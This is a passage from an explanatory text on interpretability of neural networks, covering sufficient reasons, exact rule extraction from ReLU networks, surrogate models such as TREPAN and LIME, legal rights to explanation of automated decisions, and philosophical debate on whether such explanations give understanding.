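A decision can also have several sufficient reasons. For an applicant with an income of 0.2 and a debt of 0.7, either fact alone is a sufficient reason for refusal. The income is enough because it gives a score of at most 0.4 even with no debt. Telling this applicant only about the debt would be accurate but unhelpful. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) pairs sufficient reasons with necessary ones, which identify what must change for the decision to change. Here the necessary reason is "income of 0.2 or debt of 0.7". The refusal stands as long as either fact remains, so the applicant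 has to change both.

The guarantee depends on which inputs are possible. If incomes could go up to 1.5, a debt of 0.7 would no longer be sufficient, because any income above 1.15 would outweigh it. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) defines sufficient reasons in a way that ignores combinations of inputs that cannot occur. This can make a reason shorter, but whoever gives it has to know which combinations can occur.

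The facts can also be stated more or less specifically. "The debt was 0.7" is enough to guarantee refusal, but so is the weaker statement "the debt was at least 0.625", from which the applicant can also learn how far the debt has to fall before income makes any difference. *Logic for Explainable AI* makes the same point about what it calls general sufficient reasons, which give more information about a decision because they place weaker conditions on the input.

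A sufficient reason connects the input to the output without intermediate steps, so it is not a sequential logic. It is exact and can be much shorter than a sequential logic, but finding a sufficient reason gets hard as networks grow.

### How many rules a network contains

Two ReLU neurons have up to four on/off patterns, and n neurons have up to 2ⁿ, so thirty could have more than a billion. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, points out that a first layer of 64 units already gives 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion.

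Many patterns are impossible. Add a third neuron to the loan network, h₃ = max(0, d − 0.8), and there are eight patterns on paper. But h₃ can only be on when the debt is above 0.8, and then h₂ is on as well, so two of the eight never occur. The number of inputs also sets a limit. In the loan example each neuron in a first layer draws one straight line across the square of possible applicants, and a hundred lines can cut a square into at most 5,051 pieces, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) proves a general bound. For m inputs and n hidden layers of k ReLU neurons each, the number of patterns grows no faster than

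$$k^{mn}$$

For two inputs this is a severe restriction, but for an image with hundreds of pixels it hardly restricts anything.

In practice, networks stay well below such limits. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that a network with random starting weights has, on average, far fewer patterns than the theoretical maximum, and its experiments indicate that the number stays low throughout training. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018), Chu, Hu and colleagues counted the patterns in small trained networks. One with 22 hidden neurons had 266 patterns out of more than four million possible. Two others, each with ten hidden neurons, had 78 and 23 out of a possible 1,024.

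These counts matter much less for explaining a single output than for extracting all of a network's rules, since one input produces one pattern and only one rule applies to it. Nguyen and colleagues found that extracting the complete set of rules took 1.94 seconds for a network with 10 hidden neurons, 34 minutes for one with 20, and about 24 days for one with 30. Every ten additional neurons multiplied the time by roughly a thousand, as expected if each neuron doubles it. Extracting the rule for one input took an average of 0.0035 seconds.

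The main obstacle to explaining one answer is therefore what the one rule behind it looks like, rather than the astronomical number of patterns, which is often given as the reason exact rules are hopeless.

### Exact rules and exact trees

The method behind all these conversions is the substitution from the loan example. Once the on/off pattern is known, every ReLU neuron multiplies its total by either 1 or 0. For a network with one hidden layer the score becomes

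$$s=c+\sum_j v_j\,a_j\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i+b_j\Big)$$

where aⱼ is 1 if neuron j is on and 0 if it is off, wⱼᵢ and bⱼ are the neuron's weights and constant, vⱼ is its weight in the score, and c is the output's own constant. Multiplying out the brackets leaves one weight for each input plus a constant. With more layers, the program repeats the substitution from the bottom up. It can therefore write every neuron's total, however deep the neuron is, as a weighted sum of the original inputs.

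Chu and colleagues prove that the inputs sharing a pattern form a single convex region with flat sides. The explanation of an output then consists of the conditions that put the input in its region and the weighted sum that applies there.

A decision tree combines the regions. The first split is on whether the first neuron is on, the next is on whether the second neuron is on, and so on, until each path ends in a weighted sum. Splits for later layers differ between branches because the formula for a deep neuron depends on which earlier neurons are on. Monke and colleagues work through a network with hidden layers of two and three neurons, whose full tree has five levels of splits and 32 on/off patterns. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network, and describes finding and storing all the regions as a challenge.

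For a tiny network the result can be very clear. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute the square of a number, using examples between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 endings, but many of the questions were redundant (a number below −1.16 is also below 0.32), and removing them left five endings. For any input above 1, the network's output is 3.47x − 2.83. An input of 2 gives 4.11, which is close to 4, but an input of 10 gives 31.87 instead of 100. This short rule describes the network faithfully, and it shows that the network has learned nothing about squaring that would carry over to larger numbers. Saying "because 2 times 2 is 4" would justify the answer better than the rule does, but it would be false as an explanation of how the network produced it.

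Nguyen and colleagues give a less encouraging example, using networks trained to decide from the amounts of red, green and blue whether a colour is human skin. An ordinary decision tree that approximates the network gives a rule with three conditions: a colour is skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. Such trees matched the networks on about 92% of the test data. The exact rule they print has eleven conditions, one for each of the ten hidden neurons and one for the output. The first is −0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red > −5.23, and the other ten are similar.

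The rule has only three inputs, all familiar, and eleven conditions. Yet hardly anyone who read it would feel that they understood why the colour was classified as skin, because each condition mixes the colours in proportions that correspond to nothing familiar. This suggests that familiar inputs and simple arithmetic are not enough to make a step intelligible. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest drawing the rule as an area on a colour chart, which works well as long as there are only two or three inputs.

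*Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees* (Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that people consider decision trees interpretable as long as they are shallow enough for a few input facts to explain each decision. The paper also reports that trees weighing several inputs in one question can be more compact than ordinary ones without becoming harder to explain. But the trees that come from networks tend to weigh every input in every question. If a ReLU network had 650,000 neurons, as many as the image recogniser of 2012 had, explaining its output for one photograph would take about 650,000 conditions, before removing redundant ones.

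Newer conversion programs save time and memory without making the rules easier to read. Monke and colleagues' program builds only the paths that the available data use and adds others when a new input needs them. Extrapolating from their measurements, they estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take their program between 3 and 30 minutes and the one by Nguyen and colleagues around 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. The second figure may be too low, since it assumes that the time grows as a power of the number of neurons instead of doubling with each one. Monke and colleagues' program could still need hundreds of gigabytes of memory at that size. They write that because the trees are about as complex as the networks, their "interpretability remains theoretical in nature" unless someone finds a way to simplify them.

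An explanation can sometimes be simplified and remain exact. Chu and colleagues trained networks to tell ankle boots from bags, and coats from pullovers, in images of 784 pixels. They drew the 784 weights of a region's formula as a picture. For boots and bags, the picture highlighted the ankle and heel of the boot and an upper corner of the bag. For coats and pullovers, it was cluttered and hard to understand. They then trained new networks under constraints that ruled out negative weights and encouraged most weights to be zero. The pictures for coats now showed the collar and breast, and accuracy on new images was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% without the constraints. In the constrained network for boots and bags, two conditions were enough to define the region that contained all but 12 of the 8,000 training images.

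This is good evidence that an exact rule can sometimes be readable, but the networks had only ten hidden neurons and distinguished between two kinds of clothing. The constraints also produced a different network, trained to be explainable, so the clear pictures of collars don't explain the original network's decisions.

All these exact conversions need activation functions made of straight pieces. A smooth function such as the old squashing function has none, and Aytekin notes that the equivalent tree would be infinitely wide even for a single neuron. Monke and colleagues approximate smooth functions with short straight segments, which adds many more branches and makes the conversion somewhat less exact. Most large language models use smooth functions and multiply activations by one another, so their outputs do not reduce to a finite list of weighted sums.

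For any network, a program can print a trace of one output, an ordered derivation in which every line follows from earlier lines by a stated rule and nothing is misreported. In that sense an exact logic always exists. The serious complaint is that nobody can produce an exact logic that is also short and made of steps people understand. The skin rule shows that a chain can be exact and fairly short without being made of steps people understand.

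## What people would understand if they had one

People may want a step-by-step account of a neural network so that they can predict its outputs, find out why it gave one answer and not another, get a different answer, detect a bad reason, contest a decision or learn something about the world. Only calculating the exact output clearly requires every step. For the other purposes, a few facts that are true of the network will often be enough, and sometimes the most important fact is one that no account of the network's steps would contain.

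### Predicting the output

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model "simulatable" if a person can work through the whole calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. The loan network with two hidden neurons passes this test. Whether a model passes depends more on its size than its type, so Lipton argues that linear models and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a big enough one is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

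The calculation for one input can be much shorter than the model. A balanced decision tree with 1,023 questions would take a long time to read, but classifying any one input uses only ten of them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still applies this standard, and caps the depth of its decision trees so that people can trace a path through them.

Predicting an output by hand is rarely worth the trouble, because anyone with access to the network can run it. But it matters to people who have to apply a rule from memory, such as field workers, and it is a useful test of whether people have learned anything from an explanation. If a network is right 95% of the time, though, people who ignore the explanation and give the right answer will still match its output 95% of the time. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a test that avoids this problem by balancing cases the network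 gets right against cases it gets wrong, and that also asks people to predict what the network will do with edited inputs.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested 3,800 people in four experiments. Their model was a simple formula for predicting apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. Participants saw a version with either two or eight inputs, and were shown either its weights or only its predictions. On ordinary apartments all the versions predicted the same prices (to the nearest $100,000), so any difference in people's behavior came from what they saw of the model.

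In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments. About four-fifths of them then guessed what the model would predict for new ones, while the rest had no model and estimated prices. People who saw the two-input formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, guessed the model's predictions most accurately. Those who saw all eight weights were the least accurate. They did worse than people who saw no weights, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same results.

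The eight-input formula is a complete step-by-step explanation, because its eight multiplications and a sum, nearly all in familiar terms, are exactly what the model computes. Anyone with a calculator could have worked out every price the model predicted. Even so, eight steps were too many for the way the participants used them. They had little reason to do the arithmetic, since the researchers paid everyone a flat $2.50, but most people who receive an explanation in ordinary life won't do it either.

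### Why this output and not another

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to each other. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick out one or two causes, and they usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't state the alternative, which Miller calls the "foil". If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but not when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that just as well.

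Miller's main example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. Suppose it labels a picture as a beetle. In Miller's simplified table, beetles have six legs and spiders have eight, so "it has six legs" explains why the label was not "spider". Flies also have six legs, so explaining why the label was not "fly" requires the only difference the table gives between the two, which is that beetles have two eyes and flies have five. Explaining the label without comparing it to a particular alternative would take the beetle's whole row of the table.

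A contrastive explanation is therefore much shorter than a step-by-step one, but it still has to be faithful, meaning that it names the difference the program used. Beetles differ from spiders in their eyes and wings as well as their legs. If the program used only the wings, "because it has six legs" would describe the animal correctly but would not explain the label. Finding out which difference a deep network used can be hard.

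According to Miller, the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think that some "why" questions concern a plain fact and have no foil, and that the answer must then follow an unbroken causal chain. They believe people ask these questions mostly out of curiosity, and ask contrastive ones when something surprises them. A demand for a sequential logic looks like a plain-fact question, which is reasonable to ask but probably not what a surprised user wants to know first.

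Short answers can also add up to a step-by-step explanation. In Miller's imaginary dialogue, the user asks why the program chose "spider" over "beetle", then how it knows there are eight legs, then how it knows that spiders have eight. In turn, the program cites the legs, highlights them in the picture, and points to its training examples. A doctor could question MYCIN in much the same way. The user gets only the steps they ask for, but the system must have all of them available.

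People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is faithful. Miller reports that people find explanations with fewer causes more believable, and notes that a convincing explanation might win more trust than the one most likely to be true.

### Getting a different output

An applicant who wants the loan next time needs to know what to change. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) discusses "counterfactual" explanations, which identify changes to the input that would have led to another outcome. In the loan example, a debt below 0.575 would have been enough. A program can find such a change by trying different inputs until the output changes, without examining the inside of the network.

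The difficulty is finding a meaningful change. Lipton describes how researchers made image classifiers fail by altering pictures too slightly for people to notice. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples, and *Semantics and explanation* examines why searching for counterfactual explanations in deep networks produces them. An explanation such as "It would have been a cat if these 900 pixels had been very slightly darker" may be accurate, but it doesn't help anyone understand what the network classifies as a cat.

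Even a meaningful change may not make an applicant more likely to repay. Lipton points out that people can raise their credit scores by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount. Someone who owes $2,000 on a $5,000 limit is using 40% of it. If the limit rises to $8,000, the figure drops to 25%, but the person is no better able to repay. An explanation that prompts this change helps the applicant but makes the lender's score a slightly worse predictor of repayment.

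### A bad reason behind a good score

Lipton also retells a case from a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that was keeping them alive.

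Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with aggressive treatment, 20% would die without it, and 10% of other patients die. A model that predicts 5% for the asthmatic patients matches the hospital's records, including any that researchers hold back for testing. The prediction becomes badly wrong only if someone uses it to justify withholding the aggressive treatment, because 20% of the asthmatic patients would then die.

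To spot the problem, a doctor needs to know only that asthma lowers the model's predicted risk. A full step-by-step explanation would include this, but it would not mention the treatment unless the treatment was one of the inputs. Otherwise, the doctor has to supply that part from knowing how hospitals work. An explanation of a single prediction would show the effect of asthma only if that patient had asthma, so a summary of how each input affects the predicted risk for all patients would be a better place to look.

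The apartment experiments show that people can easily miss a model's fault even when they can see its cause. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the weights that their formula would overvalue bathrooms, so they invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms alone add $700,000 to the predicted price. In both the first and second experiments, participants who saw the weights gave estimates closer to the inflated prediction than those who did not. They also made less accurate estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had no model did better on that apartment than people who had one.

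In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. This time, seeing the weights did not make people worse at correcting the mistakes. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had earlier distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this in a fourth experiment, where half of the 800 participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but the weights made no significant difference when there was one. The warning also improved estimates.

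The formula did not help people rely on the model more sensibly on ordinary apartments either. Their estimates were less accurate than the model's, so on average they would have done better to copy it. People who saw the two-input formula strayed from the predictions as much as people who saw an eight-input model with no weights. In the first experiment they did report slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not act on it. The third experiment also measured the "weight of advice":

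$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction, and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.1 million has given the advice a weight of 0.25. Again there was no significant difference between the two groups. It also made no difference whether the screen attributed the predictions to a model or to a human expert.

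The participants were members of the public, recruited online, who used one simple formula for one task. The results don't show that a doctor would overlook the asthma rule, and the researchers expect that specialists might behave differently. But the results are evidence against the assumption that people who can see a model's reasoning will notice when it goes wrong. The researchers found the bathroom problem because they were looking for faults, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment. A one-line warning about the apartment helped the participants more than an exact account of the model.

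### Contesting a decision

In European Union law, explanations are mainly meant to let people challenge decisions. When a fully automated decision significantly affects someone, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the law allows the decision because of a contract or the person's consent, they can also demand human intervention and contest the result. Lipton asked in 2016 how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

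The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, the credit agency behind the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score and other information indicating that her credit was very good. An Austrian court then had to decide what the agency was required to tell her. The court's expert proposed that the agency disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

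The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests instead telling people how far different data would have led to a different result.

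So handing over a trace would not satisfy the court, which wants something shorter than the complete step-by-step logic. A plausible story would not satisfy it either, because the words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. The court did not say how a company could produce a faithful summary of a deep network.

CK would also have had trouble checking whatever the agency told her. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Companies cannot avoid the duty to provide information by leaving the final decision to a customer. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

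To contest a decision effectively, a person needs to know which facts affected it and whether correcting one would change the outcome. If a bank gives only one of two sufficient reasons for refusing a loan, the applicant might disprove it and still be refused. A list of all the sufficient reasons would prevent this without describing any of the network's steps.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that it applies even when a human makes the final decision. Its starting date is open to argument. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, this year's amendments postponed only certain obligations and types of system, and the Act's general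 date of 2 August 2026 still stands. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems, which suggests that it already applies. But it depends on the list of high-risk uses, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new application date for the systems on that list, so a company could argue that the right has no effect until then.

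American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. A lender cannot just say that the applicant did not reach the required score, and the rule makes no exception for neural networks. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered. But the official commentary allows a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The law therefore requires little more than that the reasons be faithful to the decision, and an applicant could receive a lawful answer without learning what to change.

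### Learning about the world

A scientist may care more about what a network reveals about a disease than about the network itself. The philosopher Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* argues that the main obstacle to this kind of understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the real phenomenon, rather than opacity. Sullivan's first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coins sit on a checkerboard and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, which shows that fairly mild preferences could segregate a city. To find out whether they did segregate a real city, researchers would need evidence about how people there choose their homes, which more detail about the program would not provide.

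Sullivan then compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque:

- A network that recognises melanoma from photographs can help doctors understand which moles need attention, because a great deal of research already connects the appearance of moles to cancer.
- Deep Patient, which learned from the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical conditions but gives less understanding of why people develop them. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so that having had the test reveals little about a patient. Sullivan infers that the network was partly following doctors' decisions to order tests.
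- A third network guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Shown two people, with five pictures of each, it picked out the gay one 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose for such pictures.

Sullivan concludes that evidence explains the difference in understanding, since the networks are equally opaque. The comparison shows that evidence matters, but it can't rule out that opacity matters too, because it never varies the opacity. People could see how weak the link was in the dating-site case partly because they knew something about the network, namely that it used grooming. Sullivan partly allows for this, accepting that a modeller needs a rough idea of which features a network picks up.

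In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Claus Beisbart gives opacity a larger role. Beisbart holds that people understand why something happened only if they have a largely correct explanation, accept it for good reasons, and can reason with it, for instance about what would have happened in slightly different conditions. A forecaster whose network predicts a thunderstorm, for example, knows yesterday's temperatures and pressures, knows that the network is usually right, and can conclude that a storm is likely. This argument is sound, but it contains no known law, cause or mechanism. The network may have captured one, but the forecaster can't tell whether it has.

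A conventional weather simulation also does too much arithmetic for anyone to follow, but people know that it contains laws of nature because its programmers built in the equations that govern moving air. Beisbart concludes that the amount of computation is not the real problem. People lack a description of what the network does in terms of the weather. Such a description would be something like a sequential logic, although it could leave out many steps.

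Beisbart objects that Sullivan's link uncertainty can be low while understanding is still missing, because strong evidence that a network tracks real correlations does not explain why they hold. Similarly, a perfectly faithful account of the pneumonia model's steps would include "asthma lowers the risk of death", which would mislead a reader who took it as a medical fact.

Scientists have sometimes found a law inside a network. Lemos and colleagues trained one on the movements of the planets and showed that it had recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". People may find it harder to extract ideas they don't already have, though researchers have taught chess grandmasters some concepts from AlphaZero.

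People can also learn from a model without looking inside it. Knüsel and Baumberger used a random forest that had learned to predict the Earth's surface temperature from the factors that heat and cool the atmosphere. They ran it with and without the human contribution, and it reproduced the observed warming only when that contribution was included. This method works if the model captures the real relationships and if nothing else that matters changes along with the chosen input. Checking those conditions requires prior knowledge of the climate. If they hold, the result points to human activity as a cause of the warming, but a scientist who had only this model would still not know how greenhouse gases trap heat.

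## Rules fitted to a network from outside

An exact set of rules for a network is usually too long or too strange to read. In the oldest response to the black-box critique, researchers give up exactness, fit a simpler model, called a surrogate model, to the network's behaviour, and read that instead. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the idea to the late 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems that stored their knowledge in a neural network and wrote a routine to extract if-then rules from a simple network.

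In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed these methods and warned that trained networks might not reach their full potential without some way of explaining them. They sorted the methods by how much they use a network's internals. Decompositional methods derive rules for each neuron and then combine them, much as the exact conversions do. Pedagogical methods learn rules only from the outputs that the network gives for various inputs. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

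The survey also proposed four standards for judging the rules, which Zhou describes as the prevailing ones in 2004. They are fidelity, accuracy, consistency between training sessions, and comprehensibility, which researchers measured by counting rules and conditions. Fidelity here is the percentage of test cases on which the rules and the network give the same output, even if they reach it in different ways.

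### Growing a tree by querying the network

TREPAN, a pedagogical method, turns a network into a decision tree. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, start from the observation that an ordinary tree-growing program runs out of data. After four levels of yes-or-no questions, a set of 303 patients leaves about 19 at each ending, too few to choose a good fifth question. TREPAN learns from the network's answers instead of the true labels, so it can make up new inputs and run the network on them whenever it needs more. It works as follows:

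1. The program labels every training example with the network's output and starts with a tree that has a single ending.
2. It finds the ending where another question would do most to bring the tree into line with the network.
3. It gathers at least 1,000 inputs that would arrive at that ending, inventing some if necessary, and picks the question that best separates the network's outputs.
4. It tries to improve the question by adding conditions, which can produce tests such as "at least two of these three things are true".
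5. It leaves an ending alone once nearly all the inputs arriving there get the same output from the network. In the experiments it stopped altogether at 15 questions.

For the second step, the program scores each ending n by

$$f(n)=\text{reach}(n)\times(1-\text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there. An ending that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives only 10% but matches on half of them scores 0.05, so the program expands that one first.

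Craven and Shavlik tried the method on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of Congress by their votes.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Ordinary tree's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
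| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees were also small. On protein coding, TREPAN's had 10 questions with 36 conditions between them, while the ordinary tree had 155 questions.

On promoters, though, the tree and the network disagreed about one sequence in seven. Because a sequence either is a promoter or isn't, exactly one of them was right each time, and judging by the accuracy figures, it was the tree in about two-fifths of these cases. When the network makes a mistake, the rules can either copy it and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity, which Zhou calls the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two projects, and that they should ignore fidelity if they want a good readable predictor and accuracy if they want to know how the network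 works.

TREPAN is better at replacing a network than at explaining it. A hospital could replace the heart-disease network with the tree and lose 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, and the tree would then show exactly how the hospital's predictions were made. It is a much weaker account of the network, because TREPAN doesn't check how the network reached the outputs that the tree reproduces. The networks were also tiny, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 neurons.

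### LIME and the single prediction

Ras and colleagues point out that rules for one input and its neighbourhood can be more faithful to the network than rules for every possible input. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses this idea to explain single predictions by any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

Suppose a classifier has labelled an email. LIME describes the email as a list of words that are present, deletes random selections of them to make thousands of altered versions, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from the words that remain, paying most attention to the versions closest to the original. For a photograph, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. Formally, LIME searches a family of simple models, such as weighted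 sums, for the surrogate g with the smallest value of

$$\sum_{z} w(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here f is the classifier, z is an altered version of the input, and z′ is the list of words or patches left in it. The first term measures how badly g imitates f. The weight w(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A version at distance σ therefore counts 37% as much as the original, and one at twice that distance about 2%. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. In practice it caps the number of words or patches at a figure the user picks, such as six or ten.

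LIME produces a short list of weights. In an example with a flu diagnosis, sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The list has no intermediate steps, so it does not explain the output step by step, but it can expose a bad reason. One classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on ordinary web pages about the two subjects.

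In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, and three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. There was no comparison group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. Still, the explanations correctly showed that the classifier relied on snow, and they helped the students see this, roughly as the grid of weights had helped Pomerleau.

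Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models simple enough for them to know which inputs mattered, and it recovered more than 90% of those inputs. This doesn't establish that LIME does as well on deep networks, where nobody knows which inputs matter. They acknowledged that LIME can't explain some behaviour. For example, if a classifier calls sepia photographs "retro", no selection of image patches will explain why.

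Ten years later, researchers still use LIME, often as a baseline for newer methods, along with SHAP, which also scores each input's importance. But they have become more critical of it. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) caution in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* that such scores may not fully reflect how a model uses its inputs, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* makes the same criticism of after-the-fact methods in general. LIME and SHAP can also rank different inputs as most important for the same decision.

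### Explanation or rationalisation

The philosopher Will Fleisher gives the main objection its most careful form. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls it the rationalisation objection:

1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the network.
2. It is not perfectly faithful, since it sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
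4. Therefore surrogates do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black box models "must be wrong." If a surrogate matched the network perfectly, nobody would need the network. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, so in her view people can't trust any of them.

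Neither argument quite works for single outputs. In the loan network with two hidden neurons, the formula 2x − 4d + 1 gives the exact score for every applicant in one region, but it cannot replace the network because applicants in other regions need other formulas. The explanation may be wrong in a tenth of cases, but anyone with access to both models can run them on a given case and discard the explanation if the outputs differ.

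A surrogate that matches the original model's outputs for different reasons is harder to catch. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a secret program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate could imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS never did. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations.

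Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models that misdescribe their subject. The ideal gas law,

$$PV=nRT$$

relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. It treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. That is false, but a student who learns the law understands something about gases. Such falsehoods, called idealisations, make a model simple enough to grasp, mark what can be ignored, and isolate one pattern of cause and effect among many. Fleisher argues that LIME's weighted sums do the same for a network.

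This reply also explains what went wrong with COMPAS. Fleisher requires an explanation to identify causes, which are things that would change the output if someone changed them. If changing a defendant's recorded race would not change the score, "because of race" is a false explanation of the score, not an idealised one. LIME partly guards against this mistake by altering inputs and rerunning the model, which outsiders could not do with COMPAS because the program was secret.

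The loan network is a harder test. An applicant with an income of 0.55 and a debt of 0.52 scores 0.02 and needs more than 0.5 for approval. A linear surrogate fitted to very similar applicants would recover 2x − 4d + 1 exactly, and by that formula any debt below 0.4 is low enough at this income. The applicant therefore pays the debt down to 0.38. The surrogate now gives 0.58, an approval, but the network gives 0.34 and the bank refuses again. Once the debt is below 0.5, the neuron that lowers the score for heavy debt is off and each further repayment helps only half as much, so the debt had to fall below 0.3.

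The surrogate correctly showed that debt hurt the application and that paying it off would help. That is real understanding, so the third premise is too strong. The surrogate's numbers failed because the applicant used them outside the range where they were accurate. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down, but a list of weights comes with no such limits. Fleisher defends LIME's focus on small changes on the grounds that people are most likely to make those, but this applicant needed a large one.

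The comparison with physics is also weak because a weight of zero in LIME doesn't necessarily mean that a word can be ignored. In the gas law, setting the attraction between molecules to zero means that it is negligible, but LIME may give a word a weight of zero only because the user asked for six words and this one ranked seventh.

Fleisher concedes that many surrogates in use may be poorly supported, and wants people to judge them like scientific models, by how well they predict. For the loan applicant, that would have meant running the network with the proposed new debt before giving any advice, which the bank could do quickly but the applicant couldn't.

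### Models that are readable from the start

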